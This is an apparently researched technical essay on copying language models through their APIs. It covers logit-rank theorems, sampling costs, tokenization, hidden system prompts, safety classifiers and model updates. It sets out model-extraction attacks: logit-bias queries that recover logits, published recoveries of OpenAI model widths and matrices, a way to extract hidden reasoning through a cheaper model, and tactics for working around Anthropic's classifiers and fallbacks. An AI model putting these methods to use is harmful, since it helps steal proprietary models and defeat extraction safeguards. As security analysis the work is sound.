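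Any algorithm that exploits low logit rank does something like this rescaling when it predicts one prefix's logits from a weighted combination of others. Suppose the logits after some new prefix are the average of those after the recipe and those after the tax letter. After the recipe, the logit of "cumin" is 19 higher than that of "refund". After the tax letter, the logit of "refund" is 20 higher. The average is then 0.5 higher for "refund", so when the model writes one of these two words after the new prefix, it writes "cumin" 38% of the time. If the logit of "refund" had been 22 higher after the tax letter, the model would write "cumin" 18% of the time. To distinguish these cases, the copier has to measure the probability of "cumin" after the tax letter, which is around one in a billion.

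Liu and Moitra's theorem needs only samples because their algorithm combines probabilities instead of logarithms. Its weights are at most 2, so tokens too rare to appear in a copier's samples have little effect on the prediction. For example, treating a probability of 2 × 10^−9 as zero changes the prediction by at most 4 × 10^−9.

A logit oracle returns the log probabilities of both common and rare tokens in one query, but a copier who can only sample must estimate them from repeated draws. In n draws, a token with probability p appears about np times, give or take √(np). The relative error in its estimated probability is therefore about 1/√(np), and for small errors this is also the error in its log probability. Reducing that error to ε takes about 1/(pε²) draws. With ε = 0.1, a token with probability 0.1 takes about 1,000 draws, and a token with probability 10^−6 takes about 10^8.

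The problem also affects common tokens, because a mean-centered logit depends on the average log probability over the whole vocabulary, and most tokens in the vocabulary are rare.

### When samples would be enough

Golowich and colleagues describe two cases in which a sampling oracle can replace the logit oracle. In one, every mean-centered logit lies between −λ and λ, so every token's probability is at least e^(−2λ) divided by the vocabulary size. For λ = 10 and 100,000 tokens, that minimum is about 2 × 10^−14, and estimating such a token's log probability to within 0.1 takes about 5 × 10^15 draws. The guarantee holds, but the number of draws it requires grows exponentially with λ.

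In the other case, the copier can choose the temperature. At temperature 10, the same logits shrink to between −1 and 1. The copier then has to multiply its estimates by 10, so it needs ten times the precision, but about 7 × 10^9 draws are enough. A temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's *Create chat completion* allows, would reduce the number only to about 9 × 10^11. Many of the newest models don't let callers change the temperature.

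It is an open question whether a copier could manage with samples alone in general. The two-token example shows that the obvious method fails, but not that every method does. Golowich and colleagues point out that a sufficiently accurate method that uses only samples would also solve an apparently open problem about learning certain Boolean functions from queries.

Their own algorithm relies on logits to find the rare continuations that matter. Like the first algorithm of Kakade and colleagues, it checks a provisional copy against fresh samples and adds a test continuation whenever a prediction fails. It adds at most about d test continuations for each text length, ignoring logarithmic factors.

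### What partial access gives

Golowich and colleagues say that many APIs support logit queries, although they acknowledge at the end of the paper that some proprietary ones don't. This is an overstatement if a logit query has to return logits for the whole vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, knew of no commercial API that did so. APIs have instead offered a combination of three more limited features.

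OpenAI's chat API can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position in the reply, with their log probabilities. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the other 99,980 are missing. The copier knows only their total probability and that none is more likely than the least likely token returned.

These probabilities still help greatly with Liu and Moitra's algorithm. Measuring a probability of 0.31 to within 0.00005, the error allowed per token for 1,000-token texts, takes about 86 million draws, while one query could return it exactly. The probabilities also contain more information than a ranking of words. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the top 20 logits could predict details of the input that the question hadn't asked about, with better than chance accuracy after as few as 100 examples. But sampling can't supply the missing entries needed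 for logit rank either.

**Logit bias.** This setting adds a number of the caller's choice to a token's logit before sampling. Developers use it to ban or favor particular words. If the bias also affects the reported log probabilities, the copier can recover the whole vocabulary. Suppose the API reports the top five tokens, and R is the likeliest. The copier adds a large bias B to four other tokens, which brings them into the top five beside R. For each of them,

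(logit of i) − (logit of R) = (reported log probability of i) − (reported log probability of R) − B.

The rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1 affects both reported numbers equally, so it cancels. Each query reveals four logits relative to R, so 25,000 queries cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A copier can therefore simulate a logit oracle using 25,000 times as many queries, which is still polynomial.

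OpenAI's completions endpoint once let callers send a text and receive the log probability of every token in it. The sum of these values over a continuation is the log probability of that continuation given the prefix, which is what the more powerful oracle of Kakade and colleagues returns. For a 200-token continuation, one request replaces the 200 tallies in Liu and Moitra's algorithm. A copier could also collect the full list of logits in 100,000 requests by appending each vocabulary token to a prefix in turn. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI stopped returning log probabilities for prompt tokens in 2023.

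### What researchers recovered in 2024

Two groups used top log probabilities and logit bias to extract facts about commercial models. Their method relies on the last layer, which produces every list of logits by multiplying a fixed matrix by a vector of h numbers, where h is the width of the network. Any collection of lists therefore has rank at most h, and a caller can find h by collecting lists for more prompts until the rank stops growing. The lists also determine the matrix, up to an unknown h × h transformation.

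Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They didn't extract the full matrices of these two versions, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000 in queries.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 lists of logits from GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000. The rank of the matrix formed by these lists stopped growing between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true width, h, was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would push the measured rank up. They also found that once a copier has h independent lists, it needs only about h logits from each new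 prompt to calculate all the others. In their example, this reduces the queries needed per prompt from 25,000 to about 800.

These attacks work through an ordinary chat endpoint because they need many different prompts, but not specific ones. They also recover far less than the theorem guarantees. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer, which can't generate text without the other layers.

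After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI made the reported log probabilities ignore logit bias. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user dated the change to March 3 and noted that the bias still influenced the output.

With enough queries, a copier can use that remaining influence to recover the model's relative logits. At temperature zero, the API returns the token with the highest logit, so the copier can search for the smallest bias that makes the API return a given token. This bias equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. The best version of the search by Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per logit, or about 370,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

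A copier that can't set the temperature can instead add a logit bias to a token and count how often it appears. Without a bias, measuring the log odds of a token with probability 10^−6 to within 0.1 takes about 10^8 draws. A bias of 14 multiplies the token's odds by about 1.2 million, so it appears in 55% of draws. About 400 draws then give the same precision, and subtracting 14 recovers the original log odds. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias, though they warned that removing it would make APIs less useful.

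### What providers offer now

OpenAI's general API reference still describes the top 20 log probabilities, but its strongest models don't return them. According to OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 family, callers can set temperature or request log probabilities only with reasoning off. That rule excludes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and presumably GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also doesn't list log probabilities among GPT-6 Astra's features. The rule implies that callers can still get them from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

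Hidden reasoning would make token probabilities less useful even if OpenAI reported them. In the earlier soup example, the server would report either 0.9 or 0.1 for "Toast", depending on the hidden plan, and never the correct average of 0.5. The copier would have to repeat the request and average the probabilities, not their logarithms. A token that is likely only after some rare trace would be as hard to measure as it is without reported probabilities.

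Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini models and later withdrew them from newer ones. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that they were officially available on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI. By April 2026, users were reporting in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had started to reject requests for them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked Google whether this was a bug. Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that the API was working as intended and no longer returned log probabilities for "3.X models", but gave no reason and didn't mention Gemini 4. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

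It is less clear whether GPT-6 supports logit bias. OpenAI's reference still lists the setting, with values from −100 to 100, but warns that support for settings varies by model. The GPT-6 guide doesn't include it among the settings to remove.

### Which theorem each kind of access would support

The table assumes that the copier can submit any prefix and that the model answers without hidden reasoning. "Yes" means the access is sufficient if the model has the structure the theorem requires.

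| Access | Liu and Moitra (low rank) | Golowich and colleagues (low logit rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at temperature 1 | Yes | Only if the logits are bounded, at a cost exponential in the bound; otherwise an open question |
| Samples at any temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Samples with logit bias | Yes | Yes, by tallying biased tokens |
| Samples and the top 20 log probabilities | Yes, with far fewer queries | No known guarantee beyond the one for samples |
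| Top 20 log probabilities that reflect logit bias | Yes | Yes, with about 5,300 queries per prefix |
| Log probabilities of prompt tokens | Yes | Yes, with one query per vocabulary token |
| Full logit oracle | Yes | Yes, with one query per prefix |

With reasoning off, GPT-6.1 Terra appears to belong in the row for samples and the top 20 log probabilities. If it also accepts logit bias, it belongs in the row for samples with logit bias, and a copier with free choice of prefix could simulate a logit oracle for it. Logit bias can't itself provide free choice of prefix, because the bias stays the same for the whole request. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to make a model repeat one token, which puts a chosen opening into the reply, but a fixed bias can't force an arbitrary sequence such as "Fry the onions in the oil until".

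## Tokenization and the difference between text and tokens

The stealing theorems assume the copier can specify any sequence of tokens, but most APIs accept text and convert it to tokens themselves. One text can correspond to many token sequences, so a copier who can send any text still can't send every token sequence.

### How a tokenizer divides text

Most language models split text into tokens with a method called byte-pair encoding. The vocabulary starts as single bytes. The method finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text. Before merging, it usually cuts the text into chunks, mostly at the spaces between words, and no token can span two chunks. A space normally belongs to the word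 after it, so "Fry the onions" might become "Fry", " the" and " onions".

The smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary after a merge, so the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A tokenizer may always encode " cat" as one token, but a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by "c" and "at", gives the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. The sequence that the tokenizer produces is called the canonical tokenization. It is normally the only one that appears in training, and the only one that a text API passes to the model.

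### A prefix that ends inside a word

Suppose a copier wants to know which letter follows "Fry the on". After "Fry the", the model's next-token probabilities are:

| Next token | Probability | Letter after "on" |
|---|---|---|
| " onions" | 0.50 | i |
| " onion" | 0.10 | i |
| " one" | 0.02 | e |
| " on" | 0.001 | depends on the following token |
| all others, such as " garlic" | 0.379 | none, since the text doesn't match |

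The first four rows match the prefix, and their probabilities add up to 0.621. The next letter is "i" in at least 0.60 of that 0.621, so the true probability of "i" is about 0.97.

If the copier sends "Fry the on" to an API, the tokenizer produces "Fry", " the" and " on". In the training data, "onions" was always a single token, so " on" was almost never followed by "ions". After this token sequence, the model therefore gives "i" a probability near zero, which almost rules out "onions".

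*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of ending a prompt partway through a word on the small open model OLMo2-1B. After "Hello", the token " world" had a probability of 3%. After "Hello wor", the token "ld" had a probability of only 0.05%, even though the prompt already contained the first three letters of "world".

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) calls the discrepancy tokenization bias and gives a minimal example. A source generates strings of A's and B's, and the tokenizer merges two consecutive A's into one token. After the token for a single A, a perfectly trained model never produces another A, however often the source does.

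### Summing over token sequences

The correct calculation adds up every token sequence that could have produced the prefix. A sequence covers a text prefix σ if its decoded text begins with σ and only its last token runs past the end of σ. Then

P(σ) = Σ P(c), summed over all token sequences c that cover σ,

and the probability that the text continues with f is P(σf) / P(σ). The calculation with the four matching tokens above is an example, leaving out unlikely sequences such as " o" followed by "nions".

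In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) list the covering sequences of "Hello, worl" for GPT-2. The sequence that ends in the token " world" has 98.2% of the total probability, and most of the rest belongs to words such as "worldwide", so the next letter is almost certainly "d". But when they gave GPT-2 the canonical tokens of "Hello, worl", the most likely continuation produced "Hello, worlwide".

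A popular quick fix, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate a replacement that begins with the removed text. This works for "Fry the on" but fails for "Hello, worl", because the last token is just "l". Removing it leaves " wor", and the most likely replacement is "l" again.

Exact methods have to find all the covering sequences without listing every possibility. Phan and colleagues work backward from the end of the prefix. They consider each token that could overlap the end, tokenize the text before that token canonically, and discard combinations that the tokenizer would never produce. Hayase and colleagues use the fact that the tokenization of a text is fixed except near its end, so the covering sequences differ only in the last few bytes. On random 100-character strings, their method needed 0.72 more tokens of computation than ordinary use of the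 model, while listing every possibility would have taken about 10^30.

The repair makes predictions much more accurate. Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random characters and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. It was right 29% of the time without a repair, 72% with token healing and 82% with their method.

A copier can't use most of these methods through an API that returns only text.

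| Method | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token healing | The tokenizer and a way to restrict the next token | Approximate |
| Phan and colleagues; Hayase and colleagues | The tokenizer and the probabilities of all next tokens after chosen token sequences | Exact, except for noncanonical sequences |
| Rejection sampling, described by Vieira and colleagues | Whole texts generated from scratch | Exact, but takes 1/P(σ) texts per draw |
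| Backing up to a word boundary and rejecting | Continuations of text that ends at a word boundary | Nearly exact |

The last method is the practical one for a copier. To sample what follows "Fry the on", the copier submits "Fry the" and keeps only the replies that begin with " on". In the example, 62% of replies do, so each usable draw takes about 1.6 requests. The copier doesn't have to list the covering sequences, because the model generates each of them with the correct probability. An improbable fragment takes many more requests, but a copier can avoid fragments by always ending its prefixes with whole words.

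### Where word boundaries don't help

Ending prefixes with whole words works well in English because tokens don't run across the space between words. But the copier has to leave off the final space, since it is part of the next word's token. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the beginning of the proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the one-eyed man is king." When the prompt stopped after the third "the", the next word was "one" with probability 0.98. Adding a space to the end of the prompt reduced that probability to 0.0000005.

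In other kinds of text, word and punctuation boundaries fall inside tokens more often. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked seven tokenizers and found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, fell inside a token. The range was 3% to 38% in German, where the count included boundaries between the parts of compound words. For example, "Eigelb" (egg yolk) combines "Ei" and "gelb", but one tokenizer splits it into "E", "igel" and "b". In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for six of the seven tokenizers, because these tokenizers merge strings of brackets and colons.

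Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition. Qwen3-32B continued the Chinese sentences correctly 94% of the time when that part ended at a token boundary, but only 15% of the time when it ended at a word boundary inside a token. For code, accuracy fell from 88% to 5%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, possibly because they learn the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly. Hayase and colleagues' method raised accuracy to 100% in all three domains.

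A copier working with Chinese or code can back up further, such as to a line break, but must then reject more replies. The problem arises with prefill or raw completions, but hardly at all on a chat endpoint without prefill, where the chat template's markers separate the user's text from the reply.

### Replies that come back as different tokens

Even when the model wrote a prefix, the tokenizer may split it into different tokens when the copier sends it back. Suppose the model generates "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING". The API returns only the text, which the tokenizer may then encode as "HAV" and "ING", so the model continues from a different token sequence than the one it generated.

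Adding text can also change tokens that were already there. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on faster tokenization for AI agents, gives the example of a prompt ending in " pipe". If the next request adds "line", the Llama 3.1 tokenizer replaces both pieces with the single token " pipeline". Liu and Moitra's algorithm has to test every one-token extension of its representative prefixes, but a text API can't represent the extension of " pipe" by "line".

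Developers who train models on their own servers avoid these problems by passing token IDs instead of text, as *ProRL Agent* (2026) does throughout its training system. A copier using a text-only API can't do this.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often a reply's tokens change when it is converted to text and tokenized again. They sampled 2,048 replies from each of four open models in each of three settings. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, up to 5.2% of replies changed on math word problems. In all the other settings, the share was at most 0.39%, and only one of Qwen3-8B's 6,144 replies changed. Few tokens changed even in the affected replies, and the changed tokens made up at most 0.08% of all tokens sampled in any setting.

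These rates give a rough bound on the copy's error. If the copier requests one token at a time and sends the text back after each, the API's answers define one consistent distribution. That distribution matches the model's own until the model first generates a noncanonical token sequence, so the total variation distance between the two is at most about the share of replies in which this happens. A share of 0.39% would fit within an overall target of 0.05, while 5.2% would slightly exceed it. However, the replies that Dong and Qin sampled from the smallest model were fairly short, and the share rises with length. They also measured only ordinary replies, not the spliced prefixes that the algorithm needs.

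The limit is too pessimistic because it assumes that a changed tokenization ruins everything after it. Zheng and colleagues gave models questions in randomly chosen noncanonical tokenizations, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks, or 91% with one token per character. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73% and 62%, respectively. Base models often produced misspelled nonsense, apparently because they treated the odd tokens as spelling mistakes and imitated them. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the effect also depends on the language.

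A model that keeps most of its performance when a prompt is tokenized differently may still give different probabilities. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that training makes OLMo-2-7B's internal states more alike across different tokenizations of a prompt, but differences remain, and some are large enough to change whether the model solves a programming problem, even when it always picks the most likely next token. So a copier can't assume that two tokenizations of the same prefix are interchangeable to within 0.00005, the error allowed per token for 1,000-token texts.

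### Copying text instead of tokens

The copier could also treat the model as a distribution over characters or bytes instead of tokens. The theorems hold for any finite alphabet, and the covering-sequence formula defines the distribution to copy.

A text is longer in bytes than in tokens. Hayase and colleagues counted about 4.5 characters per token in English, so a 1,000-token text has about 4,500 characters, and the allowed error per symbol falls from 0.00005 to about 0.000011. But the alphabet shrinks from perhaps 100,000 tokens to 256 bytes. In the worst case, the number of draws in a tally is proportional to the size of the alphabet and to the inverse square of the allowed error. The smaller alphabet therefore divides the draws per tally by about 390, and the smaller allowed error multiplies them by about 20. The text needs 4.5 times as many tallies, but the total number of draws still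 falls to roughly a quarter. In ordinary text, where a few tokens have most of the probability, the saving would be smaller or disappear.

The rank can grow, but only polynomially. If the prefix ends inside a token, the continuation must start with the leftover letters of that token, such as "ions" after "on". If we group the covering sequences by their leftover letters and number of tokens, each group contributes at most S dimensions, where S is the rank of the token-level distribution. With texts padded to equal length, the rank is therefore at most S × T × U, where T is the number of tokens in a text and U is the number of distinct leftover endings.

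A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens averaging six characters has at most about 600,000 such endings. For 1,000-token texts, the limit is 600 million times the original rank. Liu and Moitra's theorem would still apply, but the limit is too large to be a useful query budget. The actual increase may be far smaller, since an English prefix that ends with a whole word almost never has letters left over. The summing may not preserve low logit rank, just as hidden reasoning may not.

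Building a good byte-level copy is harder in practice than in theory. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model from tokens to bytes, which turned each sampling decision into about four. In one test of a pilot version that always picked the most likely byte, 34 of 198 responses reached the length limit without a final answer, while the original model had no such failures. A copier can avoid this problem by collecting text and training the copy with its own tokenizer, as distillation usually does.

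### Hidden and changed tokenizers

Some providers don't publish their tokenizers. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that barely appear in models' training data, noted that Anthropic's programming library included a tokenizer for Claude 2 with a warning that it wasn't accurate for Claude 3. Without the tokenizer, a copier can't tell which prefixes end at a token boundary or which token sequence the model receives.

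A copier can learn part of a model's tokenization from token counts. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) points out that an API's count for a fixed kind of request is repeatable, but includes the hidden system prompt and chat template. A copier can cancel out those extra tokens by comparing the counts for two requests. If "pipe" and "pipeline" give the same count, "pipeline" is probably a single token. A copier can also see where a token ends by limiting the reply to one token, at least on models that answer without hidden reasoning.

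Reserved control tokens, such as those that mark the end of a turn, are harder to insert. If a provider's software treats typed markers as ordinary text, a copier can type the marker but can't insert the token itself, and the theorems formally require prefixes that contain it. A copier who wants only the visible text of replies can leave these tokens out of the alphabet, except for the end of the reply, which the API reports in another way.

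Providers also change tokenizers between models. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use a tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, which produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than earlier models' tokenizers. Claude Sonnet 5 brought a similar increase. A copier working token by token therefore needs about 30% more tallies for the same text. Each tally also has to be 30% more accurate, which takes about 1.7 times as many draws per tally, or about 2.2 times as many in total. A copier that works with words or characters keeps the same alphabet and text length. Both copiers have to collect new samples, because the new tokenizer comes with a new model.

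## System prompts, safety filters and model changes

A copier that multiplies thousands of tallies needs them all to describe the same distribution, which is the third item on the checklist. The network's weights only partly determine that distribution. The provider may also add instructions to the prompt, screen the answer, run the network at lower numerical precision or replace it with a newer one, sometimes without telling the caller.

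### Instructions the caller doesn't see

A provider can put a system prompt in front of every request. If the prompt never changes, the guarantee still holds, even if the copier never learns the wording. The prompt is then part of W(x), the token sequence that the chat template produces, and the copier learns the model conditioned on that prompt, which is the same model customers use.

System prompts that vary between requests are a problem for prefill. Suppose the server picks one of k system prompts at random for each request, so the answers follow a mixture of k distributions. If each distribution has rank S, the mixture has rank at most kS, because its probability table is a weighted sum of k tables. The theorem could therefore cover the mixture, but prefill wouldn't sample from it correctly, because the server picks the system prompt, like the hidden reasoning, without regard to the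 chosen opening. For example, the copier might prefill "Fry the onions" and get a continuation from a model instructed to write in French.

A system prompt that contains the date is the same for all accounts but changes overnight, so samples collected on Monday and Tuesday come from slightly different distributions. Instructions that vary by account mix distributions only if the copier pools samples from several accounts. Because an API's token count includes any hidden system prompt, a copier can check for changes to the prompt by periodically resending a fixed request and comparing the counts.

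Some hosts of open-weight models disclose that they add instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 OpenRouter endpoints that serve Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, two of which had a documented system prompt of their own. A statistical test flagged one of the two as different from the plain model in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. In a milder example, Anthropic released a version of its code execution tool in June 2026 that adds the tool's 90-second time limit to the description Claude reads. Developers select that version by name, so the added text is predictable.

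The best-known unannounced changes affected the Grok chatbot on X in 2025. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in which users got a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Mei and colleagues also found a hidden setting that could interfere with copying more than a system prompt. The Qwen developer's endpoint appears to apply a presence penalty of about 1.5, which lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared and so divides its odds by about 4.5. Some servers apply such penalties only to tokens that the model generated in the current request. There, a copier who samples "onions", moves it into the prefix and asks again removes the penalty on "onions". The second tally then follows a different rule from the first, which breaks the consistency that the proofs need.

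### What a filter does to the probabilities

Suppose a filter lets the continuation f after prefix h pass with probability a(h, f), and the server silently draws again whenever the filter blocks one. The copier then sees

p′(f | h) = p(f | h) × a(h, f) / Σ p(g | h) × a(h, g), summed over all continuations g.

For example, a model might continue "To clean the sink, mix the vinegar with" in three ways. Vinegar and bleach give off toxic chlorine gas when mixed, so the filter blocks nine in ten answers that recommend bleach.

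| Continuation | Model's probability | Chance of passing | Product | What the copier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baking soda | 0.70 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.733 |
| water | 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.262 |
| bleach | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The total variation distance between the model's distribution and the filtered one is 0.045, about 900 times the earlier allowance of 0.00005 per token. This difference matters only to a copier who wants the unfiltered model. If the filter's decision depends only on the complete text, including the prefix, and not on who wrote which part, the filtered probabilities all come from one distribution, and the API is an exact oracle for it.

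Real filters may treat the same text differently depending on whether it is in the prefix or the answer. A filter that checks only the model's new words could block "vinegar with bleach" in an answer but pass "bleach" when "vinegar with" is already in the prefix. A copier who requests one token at a time gives such a filter very little text to check. It is also uncertain whether a filtered model has low rank. A list of banned words or a format check on the whole answer multiplies the rank by a limited factor, but no such limit is known for a neural network filter.

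The copier learns more from a visible refusal than from a silent redraw. In the example, 4.5% of requests would end in refusals. If the copier counts those requests in the total, "baking soda" still appears in 70% of all requests and "water" in 25%, which are the model's true probabilities. The copier doesn't know what the answers to the refused requests would have been. If the server streams the answer as the model writes it, the copier may see even those, because "bleach" can arrive before the filter stops the reply.

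Passing blocked requests to a second model is worse if the provider doesn't label the answers. If the second model always wrote "water", that word's share would rise from 25% to 29.5%, and a copier couldn't tell why from the text.

A filter that reads only the prompt doesn't change the probabilities, but it can block a prefix entirely. The copier then can't get the row for that prefix, however many queries it sends. The theorem does not allow for missing rows, because the algorithm may pick any prefix as a representative.

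### Claude's classifiers and fallback models

Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with classifiers that screen requests and check answers as the model writes them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the same kind of classifiers for its other Fable models, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. According to Anthropic's *introducing claude fable 5 and claude mythos 5*, the restricted Mythos 5 doesn't have them.

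A refusal comes back as a normal response, usually with a category. The categories cover cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. They concern the subject of a request, so there is no obvious reason why 10,000 queries about what follows "Toast" in a soup recipe would trigger any of them. A copier asking chemistry or security questions would get more refusals.

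The "reasoning_extraction" category applies when a user asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the visible answer, for example in a scratchpad section or a field named "reasoning". When the category first appeared, Anthropic tied it to the ban in its terms of service on reverse engineering and duplicating model outputs. Without this category, a copier could ask for the hidden trace as ordinary text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct attack from earlier work, in which the attacker sends a model's encrypted reasoning to a cheaper model from the same family and has the cheaper model write it out word for word. Anthropic's newer limits on which Claude models can read each other's reasoning should make this attack harder.

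Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output when a classifier stops a reply midway, but a copier tallying first tokens should keep it, because discarding the stopped replies would produce the filtered probabilities in the table. The copier should also keep refusals that the model writes, since they are part of the distribution it wants to copy. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that classifier refusals and model-written refusals arrive with the same stop reason, and that the category identifies the classifier.

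Fallback to another model is optional in the API. A developer can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one, and the response identifies the model that answered. If a classifier stops a streamed reply midway, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so the reply can begin with Fable 5 and end with Opus 4.8. If the reply isn't streamed, the fallback model starts it again from the beginning.

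After a fallback, Anthropic's servers store a fingerprint of the conversation for about an hour and send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. A copier who repeats one prefix thousands of times with fallbacks on could therefore trigger the classifier once and then collect draws from the wrong model. Those draws wouldn't be independent of earlier ones, which violates the second item on the checklist. The copier can avoid this by leaving fallbacks off.

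Anthropic's own apps don't offer that choice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the apps automatically sent flagged Fable 5 prompts to Opus 4.8. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had answered.

### Rounding and server load

A server may compute slightly different probabilities from one request to the next, even with the same weights and prompt. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

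Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can affect the order in which they add numbers. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that nearly all language model servers give varying results mainly because their load, and therefore their batch size, varies. In *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, msuiche reports that the lab sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. The lab also published code that removes the effect of batch size and ran the model Qwen3-8B with it, but msuiche describes a trade-off with speed.

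At temperature zero, a tiny change can flip the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the answer then diverges. A copier sampling at temperature 1 expects answers to vary and only needs the probabilities to stay constant, but they are not exactly constant. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and found that the log probabilities of the possible replies fluctuated around their averages.

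Much of this noise averages out. Suppose rounding moves one token's logit up or down by 0.125, the step size of the BF16 format for values between 16 and 32. A token with probability 0.5 then has a probability of 0.531 in some requests and 0.469 in others, and the tally converges to 0.5. At other probabilities, the noise doesn't cancel completely. A token with probability 0.1 would average 0.1006, and that difference of 0.0006 is still about 11 times the allowance.

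However, if the noise is independent at each token, these averages define a single distribution over whole texts. If that distribution has low rank, the copier can learn it. This argument fails if the noise depends on when the copier sends its requests. For example, ten thousand requests sent in one burst may run under the same server load, which would push their rounding errors in the same direction.

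### Updates, aliases and retired models

Providers intend some model names to switch to new versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company pointed "chat-latest" to a new version on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, so no version lasted longer than 43 days in that period. A copier would do better with a snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to change.

The software that runs a snapshot can still change. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster through its API and said that the weights were the same. Faster code may add numbers in a different order, which can change the probabilities even when the weights stay the same. Providers also retire snapshots. Anthropic announced on June 5 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and from August 5 requests to that model returned errors. A copier could still use the tallies it had already collected but could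 no longer add to them.

Bugs can also change the distribution. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If 16% of answers come from a faulty setup, an estimated probability can be off by as much as 0.16, which is 3,200 times the allowance.

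Companies that host other people's models have further reasons to change them. Many store the weights with fewer bits, called quantization, to save memory and computing time. In January 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model and listed the change in its public log. Unofficial resellers can be less open. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested three of them and found statistically detectable differences between one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" and OpenAI's own on math and science questions, so a copier who bought access there might be copying a different model.

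If a model changes halfway through the copier's work, some tallies will come from the old version and some from the new. The algorithm stores and reuses each tally, so the tallies still define a single distribution. But that distribution combines parts of both versions into a model that nobody ever served, and it may not have low rank even if both versions do. The copier can tolerate this only if the versions differ by less than the allowance after every prefix, because the differences add up over the text.

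### Detecting changes from samples

Users checking whether they are getting the model they paid for have the same problem as a copier, and researchers have built tests for them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares replies to the same prompts from two sources, position by position. If replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source, the distributions probably differ. One source can be the published weights if the model is open-weight, but users of a closed model have to compare the API's replies with its earlier ones. That comparison can reveal a change but not what the provider was serving at the start.

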